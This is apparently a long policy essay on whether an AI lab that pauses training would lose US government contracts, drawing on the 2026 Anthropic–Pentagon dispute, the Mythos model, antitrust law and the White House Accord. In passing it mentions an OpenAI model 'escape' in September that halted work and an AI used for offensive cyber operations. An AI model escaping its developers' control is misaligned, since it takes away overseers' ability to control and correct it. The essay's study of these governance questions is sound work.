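In 2026, Anthropic's usefulness to the government won it allies there but did not save its Pentagon contracts. Its models ran on classified networks, and it wanted to keep supplying them, but the Pentagon replaced almost all of them within about six months. The dispute was about limits on military use of the models, not about a pause, so it is only indirect evidence, though it is the closest any AI lab has come to the backlash that a pausing lab fears.

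### How useful work could protect a lab

If the government drops a supplier, the agencies that rely on it have to find a substitute, test it and rebuild their software around it. Their staff therefore have a reason to argue against dropping the supplier, and other officials are more likely to listen to them than to the supplier itself.

A rival may also need time to qualify. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

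A pausing lab can keep existing models available with fairly little effort. According to the same order, a Claude model on the Pentagon's systems does not change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. A lab that stops training for six weeks can leave such a model running. It would still need some staff to handle problems and requests, and it would have to decide how many exemptions it can allow without defeating the purpose of the pause.

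### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary who took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, told Pirate Wires that he had found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

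On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic and the DoW*, Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

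A pausing lab should take the threat of compulsion seriously. An agency that can't do without a model may defend the company that makes it, but it may also try to force the company to keep working.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on them. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and formally designated it a supply-chain risk on March 3. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but this seems to have earned the company little goodwill, since Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during the phase-out.

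OpenAI was the first rival to benefit, announcing its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break. Anthropic had been the only company supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). But its exclusive position was already ending. In January, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) described plans to put Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, on classified and unclassified networks.

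Civilian agencies left even faster. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on the day of Trump's order. The Treasury announced its withdrawal the following Monday and had removed the models by the end of that week. Three days after the order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it evidently began looking for alternatives before it knew how much it relied on Claude. One of Anthropic's commercial partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

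Removing Anthropic's products from the military's contractors proved more difficult. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report from August, describes a letter that the Air Force sent to many of its largest contractors in mid-July. They had until September 1 to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems, or risk their Pentagon business. Within a month, the Air Force told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now.

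This reversal looks like the protection a lab would hope for, since Anthropic's products had become too embedded to remove easily. But the Air Force warned that its guidance could change again depending on the lawsuits, so legal uncertainty may explain the delay equally well. A Pentagon official called the reprieve temporary and the order to remove Anthropic absolute.

### What the courts protected

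Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the older law, which covers sensitive national security systems. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. She noted that on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The Pentagon had punished the company even though it evidently still wanted Claude.

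On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a broader law from 2018, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

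Even a complete victory in court would not restore the contracts. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier, and her earlier temporary order did not require it to use Claude. Courts can stop the government from unlawfully blacklisting a lab, but an agency that dislikes a pause can lawfully buy from someone else.

The judges also disagreed about what had provoked the Pentagon. Lin blamed Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court blamed its refusal of a contract term. If the appeals court is right, a lab that pauses without changing its military terms has much less to fear than Anthropic did. If Lin is right, the lab should worry more about how it talks about the government when it announces the pause.

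No court has considered whether a pause could make a lab a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court as holding that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions are no defence. The law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function. A halt to training probably falls outside that definition because it leaves existing products alone. A lab that withdrew a model from military use on safety grounds would be more likely to be labelled a risk.

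### Mythos and the agencies that wanted it

On April 7, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them.

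This was a pause in release with an exemption for defenders. It lasted about two months, until Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale in June with extra safeguards.

Officials received Mythos well. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let any outsiders use the model, and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials about working together on Mythos. Around the same time, according to news reports cited in the court's order, the White House budget office began preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and the NSA and NASA began deploying it.

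Neither the order nor the *Times* report mentions any official complaining that withholding the model from the public helped China. This is probably the best evidence for continuing defence work during a pause. Seven weeks after the president told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, his staff were discussing how to use the newest one.

However, the restriction gave officials an advantage, because they had early access to a powerful model that the public and most foreign governments could not use. Their welcome is weak evidence of how they would respond to a pause that left them without a new model too. The welcome was also brief. Officials told the *Times* that Mythos's abilities had alarmed people in the administration, which restricted foreigners' access to its successor in June.

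The NSA became Anthropic's most useful ally. By June it was reportedly using Mythos for offensive operations, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A senior official who had recently left the government thought giving up Mythos would be "unilateral disarmament".

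The agency was allowed to keep using Mythos on an "experimental" basis, to test military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. But parts of the agency still lost access to Mythos 5 in June, DiMolfetta reported.

The NSA's reasons would not apply to every lab. It fought to keep Mythos because it had no equal substitute at the time. If Mythos had been only slightly better than a rival's model, the NSA could have obeyed the ban without losing much. A lab that supplies office assistants or translation tools should not expect anyone to argue that dropping its products would amount to disarmament.

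The alliance was also awkward for Anthropic. It had kept Mythos from the public because the model was so good at hacking, but the NSA was using it to prepare attacks. Many people who support a pause would think political protection didn't justify helping the NSA do this.

### Google's exit from Project Maven

Google tried to reassure the Pentagon in a similar way in 2018. About 4,000 employees had signed a letter protesting its work on Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year.

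Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles a few days later. They ruled out AI for weapons, but he promised that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. This was almost the same kind of continued defence work, except that Google was ending one project permanently instead of pausing it.

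The promise did not prevent criticism. In March 2019, General Joseph Dunford, the most senior US military officer, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Trump then accused Google of helping China's military but not America's. He softened after meeting Pichai later that month, and said Pichai had assured him that Google was fully committed to the US military.

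Google was easier to criticise because it ran an AI centre in Beijing and had explored a censored search engine for China. A lab that refuses to do business in China would avoid that complaint. But critics paid much more attention to the work Google had given up than to the work it had kept, and a pausing lab should expect the same.

The Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over a large part of Maven and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for a later version. The system has since grown from analysing drone footage to suggesting targets for airstrikes. It used Anthropic's tools until the Pentagon removed them.

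Google later returned to favour. In December 2022, it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. By August 2026, the Pentagon was integrating a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release.

A lab can therefore recover from a quarrel with the Pentagon, but Google took more than three years to win another major contract and later abandoned the rule behind its exit. Three years is a long time in frontier AI, so a lab that lost defence work over a six-week pause could not count on getting it back while the same models were still competing.

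### Replacement time and the length of a pause

An agency has little reason to start replacing a lab if the replacement would take longer than the pause. The 2026 cases give several measures of how long replacement takes.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Agreeing a deal with OpenAI after the break | Announced within hours |
| Adding a new Gemini version | 4 days after its commercial release |
| Removing Claude from the Treasury | Less than a week after the department's announcement |
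| Removing Anthropic's products from Air Force contractors' software | About 6–7 weeks allowed, then suspended |
| Removing Claude from Pentagon systems | 180 days allowed; nearly finished after about 5½ months, according to officials |
| Vetting Anthropic for Top Secret work | 18 months |

The longer replacement times are encouraging. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is less than a quarter of the 180 days the Pentagon gave itself to remove Claude, and OpenAI's halts of six days and two weeks were shorter still. At that pace, an agency that began a full replacement on the day a pause was announced would still be using the old model when training restarted.

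Leaving may take longer than the 180 days in a normal year. The Pentagon's leaders were determined to leave, and the president had ordered every agency to do so. An agency that was merely uneasy about a pause would have less authority to hurry its staff and contractors.

But the shorter times matter more to a lab if its rivals are already approved. The Pentagon could add Gemini in four days because Google had already done the slow work of getting onto its systems. OpenAI had also done business with the Pentagon before the break. If an agency has several models on the same platform, its staff can start using a different one without the agency having to replace anyone.

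The Pentagon seems to have learnt from the dispute not to rely so heavily on a single AI company. In May, Michael told a *Times* reporter that doing so had been a mistake. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from Anthropic's removal because it does not depend on any single language model for any part of its work. The next lab to pause will probably be easier to replace than Anthropic was.

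A lab can also lose business without losing a contract. An agreement worth "up to" $200 million sets a maximum, so an agency can leave it in place and spend most of its money elsewhere. Outsiders would find this hard to notice.

Replacement time also helps a lab only if officials believe the pause will end when the lab says it will. If the lab gives no restart date, officials can't compare the length of the pause with the time needed to replace the lab, and a careful procurement officer would start looking for an alternative straight away. A fixed date gives the lab a better case, but each extension weakens it. Anthropic's promise to extend its delay if necessary is sensible on safety grounds but makes the delay harder for an agency to plan around.

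### When agencies want a newer model

A pause is likely to annoy military customers more as it goes on, because they want the latest models and official policy encourages them to. In his AI strategy, signed on January 9, Hegseth declared that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief. The Decoder reported that a later Navy strategy took the same view and weighed slowness specifically against "imperfect alignment", which is the opposite of the choice a lab makes when it pauses to improve alignment.

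Demand is also growing quickly. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main platform for generative AI, had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026. Many of these users will notice if one company's model stops improving while another's keeps improving.

The appeals court made a similar point about Claude. Anthropic had argued that it could not interfere with models already on the Pentagon's systems. The court answered that the Pentagon could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", so it would have to keep accepting new versions trained by Anthropic. Old models are easy to maintain during a pause because they stay the same, but this also makes them a poor long-term substitute for new ones.

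Continued defence work protects a lab's contracts much better during a release pause than during a long training pause. A lab that withholds a finished model from the public can still give it to defence agencies, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a lab that stops pretraining has no new model to give them. Anthropic's six-week delay should do little harm. But the leading American labs are so close in capability that after a pause of three or four months, a rival's model could well be better for most military purposes.

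A lab could reply that agencies gain more from using existing models well than from getting slightly better ones. The Cipher Brief published a version of this argument about China, that a three-month lead in model performance can quickly disappear if the other side is better at putting AI to military use. A pausing lab could lend engineers to agencies to help them use their current models better, as Anthropic reportedly did at the NSA. This might keep the agencies satisfied for a few months, but it would take those engineers away from the security and alignment work that was supposed to justify the pause.

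### Why one agency's support may not be enough

The NSA argued for Mythos but won only a limited exception, and the Pentagon's leaders kept removing Claude elsewhere. When the *Times* asked Michael in May whether Anthropic could do anything to regain favour, he answered "not at the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. By then, Anthropic had given the government Mythos, spent its own money on securing critical software and held friendly talks at the White House.

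Agencies that use a model have different interests from the leaders who decide which labs to punish. Losing Mythos would have directly affected the NSA's analysts, whereas Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and would have looked weak by backing down. A lab may have dozens of satisfied customers in government and still lose its contracts because one senior official has staked his reputation on removing it.

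A government's dependence on a supplier can also be a reason to drop it. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that relying on a few private AI companies gave them "effective veto power" over how the US could use the technology, and warned of "sudden disruption". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a similar argument about "mission-critical" suppliers. On this view, letting a lab decide when to stop becomes more dangerous as an agency comes to need the lab more.

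The Pentagon's case against Anthropic included such a fear. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would "cause their software to stop working", according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. But if one executive's questions could cause this much alarm, an announcement that a lab is halting part of its work could easily do the same.

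A pausing lab should therefore promise continuity in writing before it announces the pause. It could commit to keep the model versions agencies already use available throughout the pause, and to give at least 180 days' notice before withdrawing one, which is the time the Pentagon gave itself to replace Claude. Agencies could hold their own copies on systems the lab cannot reach, as they already could with Claude, so that they would not have to rely on the lab's promise.

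Such a promise would be hard to keep if the lab discovered that a model in military use was unsafe. The lab might agree in advance to warn the agency at once and let the agency decide whether to switch the model off. That would leave the decision with officials who have already said they worry more about slowness than imperfect alignment. A lab that can't accept this should exclude emergencies from its guarantee and tell the agency so, even though some customers will then look for a second supplier.

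## Would a joint pause leave officials without a rival to turn to?

An agency can replace a pausing lab only if another capable American lab is still working. A lab that pauses alone can make switching less attractive, for example by briefing officials or keeping its existing models running, but it can't remove the alternative. If every leading American lab paused at once, officials would have no better lab to give their contracts to.

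The heads of four labs took a step toward a joint pause in September 2026 by endorsing a slower pace, but officials refused the antitrust protection that Anthropic had asked for. A joint pause would also be harder to defend on competitiveness grounds than a pause at one lab, because no American competitor would be extending the country's lead in the meantime. A legally required waiting period for every lab looks more promising, but Congress has not passed one.

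### Why a joint pause is a bigger request

Labs also have their own reasons to want a joint pause. In a late June essay, the Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It warned that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that each lab may keep going because it thinks it is more careful than its competitors. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed a letter asking all labs to pause training for six months, but no lab did.

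However, a joint pause is worse for the country's lead than a pause by one lab, because no domestic rival is left to preserve it. The lead can shrink by the full length of the pause.

Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The claim about commercial advantage is plausible, because labs that slow down together keep their relative positions. Whether the United States would keep its lead depends on whether export controls and better protection against copying slow China by a similar amount.

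Officials who couldn't move a contract to a rival would have other ways to respond. They could refuse to let the labs coordinate, pay a weaker company to catch up, or try to compel the work under the Defense Production Act, as Pete Hegseth threatened to do to Anthropic in February. These are slower or more drastic than switching suppliers, so a joint pause gives the labs some protection, but officials would also have more reason to act.

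### The July letter and the September call

The first joint step was an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of frontier labs published on July 28. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines, and included Dario Amodei. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that there were more than 1,200 by the next day.

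The letter asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but it did not ask anyone to pause. OpenAI supported the letter as a company but expected the need to slow down to arise "at some point in the future", according to a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman was a little more definite on a podcast after the Hugging Face breach, saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios.

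Amodei's essay of September 12 turned the idea into a three-step plan. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, but Amodei wrote that parts of the second were legally difficult and would need government support.

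According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. They were endorsing a slowdown rather than a joint pause. Amodei had explained that pacing "does not mean halting model training", only taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it. Officials would still have had several American labs to choose from, all moving somewhat more slowly.

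The executives also disagreed about what they needed from the US government. Amodei wanted it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Altman did not think the labs had to wait for an exemption or a new law, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator and critic of large technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would give them an antitrust exemption. By October, the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the effort as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

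David Sacks gave the labs contradictory advice. He told them to go ahead and slow down without a waiver, but also wrote that the simplest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it", according to Constantin. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this, they could face the legal trouble that the waiver was meant to prevent. His reply is reassuring for a lab that slows down alone, but it leaves officials free to give that lab's work to a competitor.

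### What the White House Accord promises

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the main commitments:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use;
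- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that the government might eventually turn the measures into law. None of the clauses that Mascellino describes protects a lab that pauses. They do not mention a pause, guarantee that a paused lab will keep its contracts, or offer relief from antitrust law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements.

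The accord's signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which arguably works against a joint pause (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). This fits Sacks's view that each lab should make its own decision. He presented the accord as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, whereas Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

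A lab could still use the accord to defend a pause. Under the accord, a lab whose controls detect a serious problem during training is expected to fix it, which may require stopping. An official who complained would be criticising the lab for keeping a promise it made to the president. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI while the company's most capable models were on hold after the September escape, so the White House was evidently willing to accept a commitment from a lab during a halt. But that halt lasted six days, and the accord would be a much weaker defence for a lab that stopped before its controls had found anything.

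### What labs may agree, announce and tell the government

US antitrust law is mainly concerned with agreements, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids those that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and usually agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. A joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing or releasing products, so a court could find it illegal per se.

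Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on the way a pause is designed. In their scheme, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the other labs, which then pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. There is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if the labs sign a contract to stop together. A middle version, in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's output.

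A joint pause needs commitments, notification, verification and penalties to work, but all of these help prove that an agreement exists.

The labs also could not rely on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause aimed at catastrophic risks. But a lab's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if federal officials chose not to sue.

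The September call has already led to such a lawsuit. On September 18, paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's AI company and Google in California. They allege that Amodei's essay and the other executives' same-day replies amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. No court had ruled on the claim when Huamani wrote about it a day later. The executives had only exchanged public statements, so the case could show how little it takes for a court to find an agreement.

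The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons. A lab should therefore announce its own reasons, start date and resumption condition, and be able to show that it would have paused regardless of what its rivals did. The Anthropic Institute's offer to pause if others did the same is more useful for starting a joint pause, but riskier because it openly invites competitors to respond.

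Labs have more freedom when they talk to the government. Under a doctrine that began with the Supreme Court's *Noerr* decision in 1961, competitors may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. A lab can also tell an agency about its own planned pause and ask officials to seek the same from its rivals.

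Something similar apparently happened with the cryptography research, which labs halted because officials asked them to. An informal request may be the easiest way to arrange a joint pause that the government wants, but it does not fully protect the labs legally. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not give oil companies immunity for fixing prices. By the same reasoning, the regular meetings under the accord would not protect labs that used them to agree on a halt.

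### What an exemption would need

A joint pause would require more than Amodei's "narrow waiver" for conversations, because the labs would also need permission to act on what they discussed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request from Anthropic for guidance on what regulators would allow in safety coordination.

The most detailed options come from Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

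| Route | Who must act | What it offers | Problem for a joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Congress | Rule-of-reason treatment and damages limited to the actual harm | The act now excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Copy the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Congress | Freedom to share information about dangers | Sharing a warning is not the same as agreeing to stop |
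| Issue new guidelines on collaboration | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A signal of how federal enforcers will judge safety work | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Request a business review | Labs, then the Justice Department | The department's view of one specific proposal | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |

Only the first route deals directly with a halt. Felstead suggests that Congress could allow limits on output demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, through a transparent, time-limited process that is open to review. The exemption could apply only after a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous new capability. If a lab paused as a precaution, without such a discovery, the pause might not qualify.

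Guidelines would be quicker. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chair, opposed the withdrawal, so he may be open to new guidelines. But in September he doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that another senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

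The labs may not need an antitrust exemption for every kind of joint safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This is more plausible for shared tests and incident reports than for a halt. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also treated the question as open in November, when it asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreed slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

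An American exemption would not apply abroad. The European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and so, as Constantin notes, has no equivalent waiver to grant. Labs that sell in Europe would have to judge for themselves whether a joint pause was legal there.

### How a legal waiting period would change the contract risk

If a law required every frontier lab to stop under the same conditions, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved towards this approach on November 30, when they all asked for strict limits. Altman and Brockman set out OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*.

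Amodei made more specific proposals for legislation, which would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the pace of frontier development, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. One such limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Suppose Lab A finishes such a model on January 1, Lab B finishes an equally good one on February 15, and the wait is 75 days.

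| Who waits | Lab A can start using its model to build the next | Lab B can start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | January 1 | February 15 | A is 45 days ahead |
| Only A | March 17 | February 15 | B is 30 days ahead |
| Both | March 17 | May 1 | A is 45 days ahead |

If Lab A waits alone, an official who expects the next model to matter has a reason to move to Lab B. If the law makes both labs wait, Lab A keeps its lead and the official gains nothing by switching. The official also can't accuse Lab A of putting its own preferences before the national interest, since the lab had no choice.

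Anthropic promised to wait only 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in this way, but proposed that everyone wait at least four times as long. This suggests that a lab can be much more cautious when its competitors have to be cautious too.

The wait would restrict how a lab uses a new model internally, but not necessarily its sales. If the model was safe enough to release, agencies could buy it during the wait, so the immediate risk to contracts would be small. A legal halt to pretraining or release would affect customers more, but if it covered every capable lab at the same time, they would still have no better American supplier to turn to.

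A fixed period could leave a lab that needs longer pausing alone. If the law requires 75 days and the lab still doesn't trust its model on day 76, officials may ask why it isn't satisfied with a period that Congress considered sufficient. The law could prevent this by setting a minimum wait and ending the pause only when outside evaluators are satisfied.

Passing any such law would be difficult. Felstead thought in June that congressional action was the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Even if the new Democratic majority in the House passed a bill, it would still have to pass the Senate and then get either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

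### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics think the labs want joint limits to protect their businesses. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* questioned Amodei's warnings because of his large financial stake in the AI race. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", although they support properly structured safety talks. Their article appeared in the *Washington Monthly*, so suspicion of the labs extends beyond Trump's allies.

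The critics' concern is reasonable. If the leading labs all stopped training, they would save a great deal of money while subscribers kept paying for the same models, and none would have to fear that a competitor was about to release a better one. Rules requiring expensive audits could also keep smaller companies out.

Amodei's reply that Anthropic's proposals exempt smaller companies is somewhat persuasive here. A pause that binds only the leaders would give everyone else time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to keep competitors out. Trump's own objection partly supports this reply. He asked why the industry's leaders wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and rules with that effect would do little to protect them from competition.

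Officials could judge a joint pause better by its terms than by anyone's motives. It would look much less like a cartel if someone other than the labs decided when it started and ended, the antitrust exemption expired automatically, and the labs could not discuss prices, customers or products. Officials would have good reason to be suspicious of labs that refused these terms.

### Labs outside the agreement

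A joint pause protects its members' contracts only if every capable American lab joins. Meta is an obvious candidate to stay out. Some of its employees signed the July letter and Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord, but Huamani does not list him among the executives who backed Amodei's call in September. An outsider's model may be good enough for office work even if it is somewhat weaker than the best models and can't replace the one that the NSA uses to find software flaws.

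A member could also leave the pause. If each of four labs had an independent 90% chance of keeping to it, the chance that all four did would be only about 66%. With six labs, it would be about 53%. The 90% figure is invented, and good verification could improve the odds, but officials would make leaving more tempting by offering contracts to any lab that kept working. Musk's company could benefit especially quickly, because the Pentagon was already planning in January to put the company's Grok models on classified networks.

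A Chinese lab that kept training would not take the contracts, but it would give officials a reason to press the American labs to restart, and that reason would grow stronger with each week of the pause. One of the Anthropic Institute's conditions for a meaningful pause is that labs in several countries take part. Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed to share information about AI dangers, which is useful but far short of a commitment to stop.

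The labs could reassure officials by agreeing to end the pause early if a foreign competitor came within a stated distance of the frontier. But they would need a reliable way to measure that distance, and published estimates range from about three to seven months. The labs would also have to count any American lab outside the agreement as a competitor, or it could overtake them while they waited. But then one lab that refused to stop could end the pause for all of them.

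## When do these measures weaken the pause itself?

A single lab can prevent or end a joint pause by refusing to stop work. Officials can weaken a pause less visibly by accepting it on terms that let most of the work continue.

A lab weakens its pause if it wins officials' support by stopping less of its work, or if it moves the freed staff and computing power to other work that makes its models stronger. Outsiders currently have little chance of noticing such a move. The lab can brief officials, submit to their tests and keep supplying their agencies without weakening the pause.

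### Why a cheap pause is weak evidence of danger

Officials who can't examine a lab's models may treat the pause itself as evidence of danger, reasoning that a lab wouldn't give up so much unless it was worried. Economists call such an act a costly signal.

The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't directly see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see a degree. A degree is informative if capable people can get it at a lower cost than others can. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* sets this out with two groups of workers whose "monetary and psychic" costs differ.

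Suppose a degree raises someone's lifetime pay by $40,000, and getting it costs a capable student $25,000 in money and effort but a weaker student $50,000. Only the capable student enrols, so employers can treat the degree as a sign of ability. If an easier course cut the weaker student's cost to $35,000, both would enrol and employers could no longer use the degree to tell them apart.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) applied the idea to governments that want others to believe their threats and promises. Leaders can sink costs by doing something that is expensive whatever happens next, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by making a commitment that their public will punish them for breaking.

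A pausing lab gives up weeks of training that it can't recover, and it could also tie its hands by publicly promising to stay stopped until a named outsider is satisfied. Anthropic's promise to extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its own progress binds it only loosely, because nobody else can declare that it has fallen short. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) says that a company's promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe, and that a company that slows down now makes coordination much easier.

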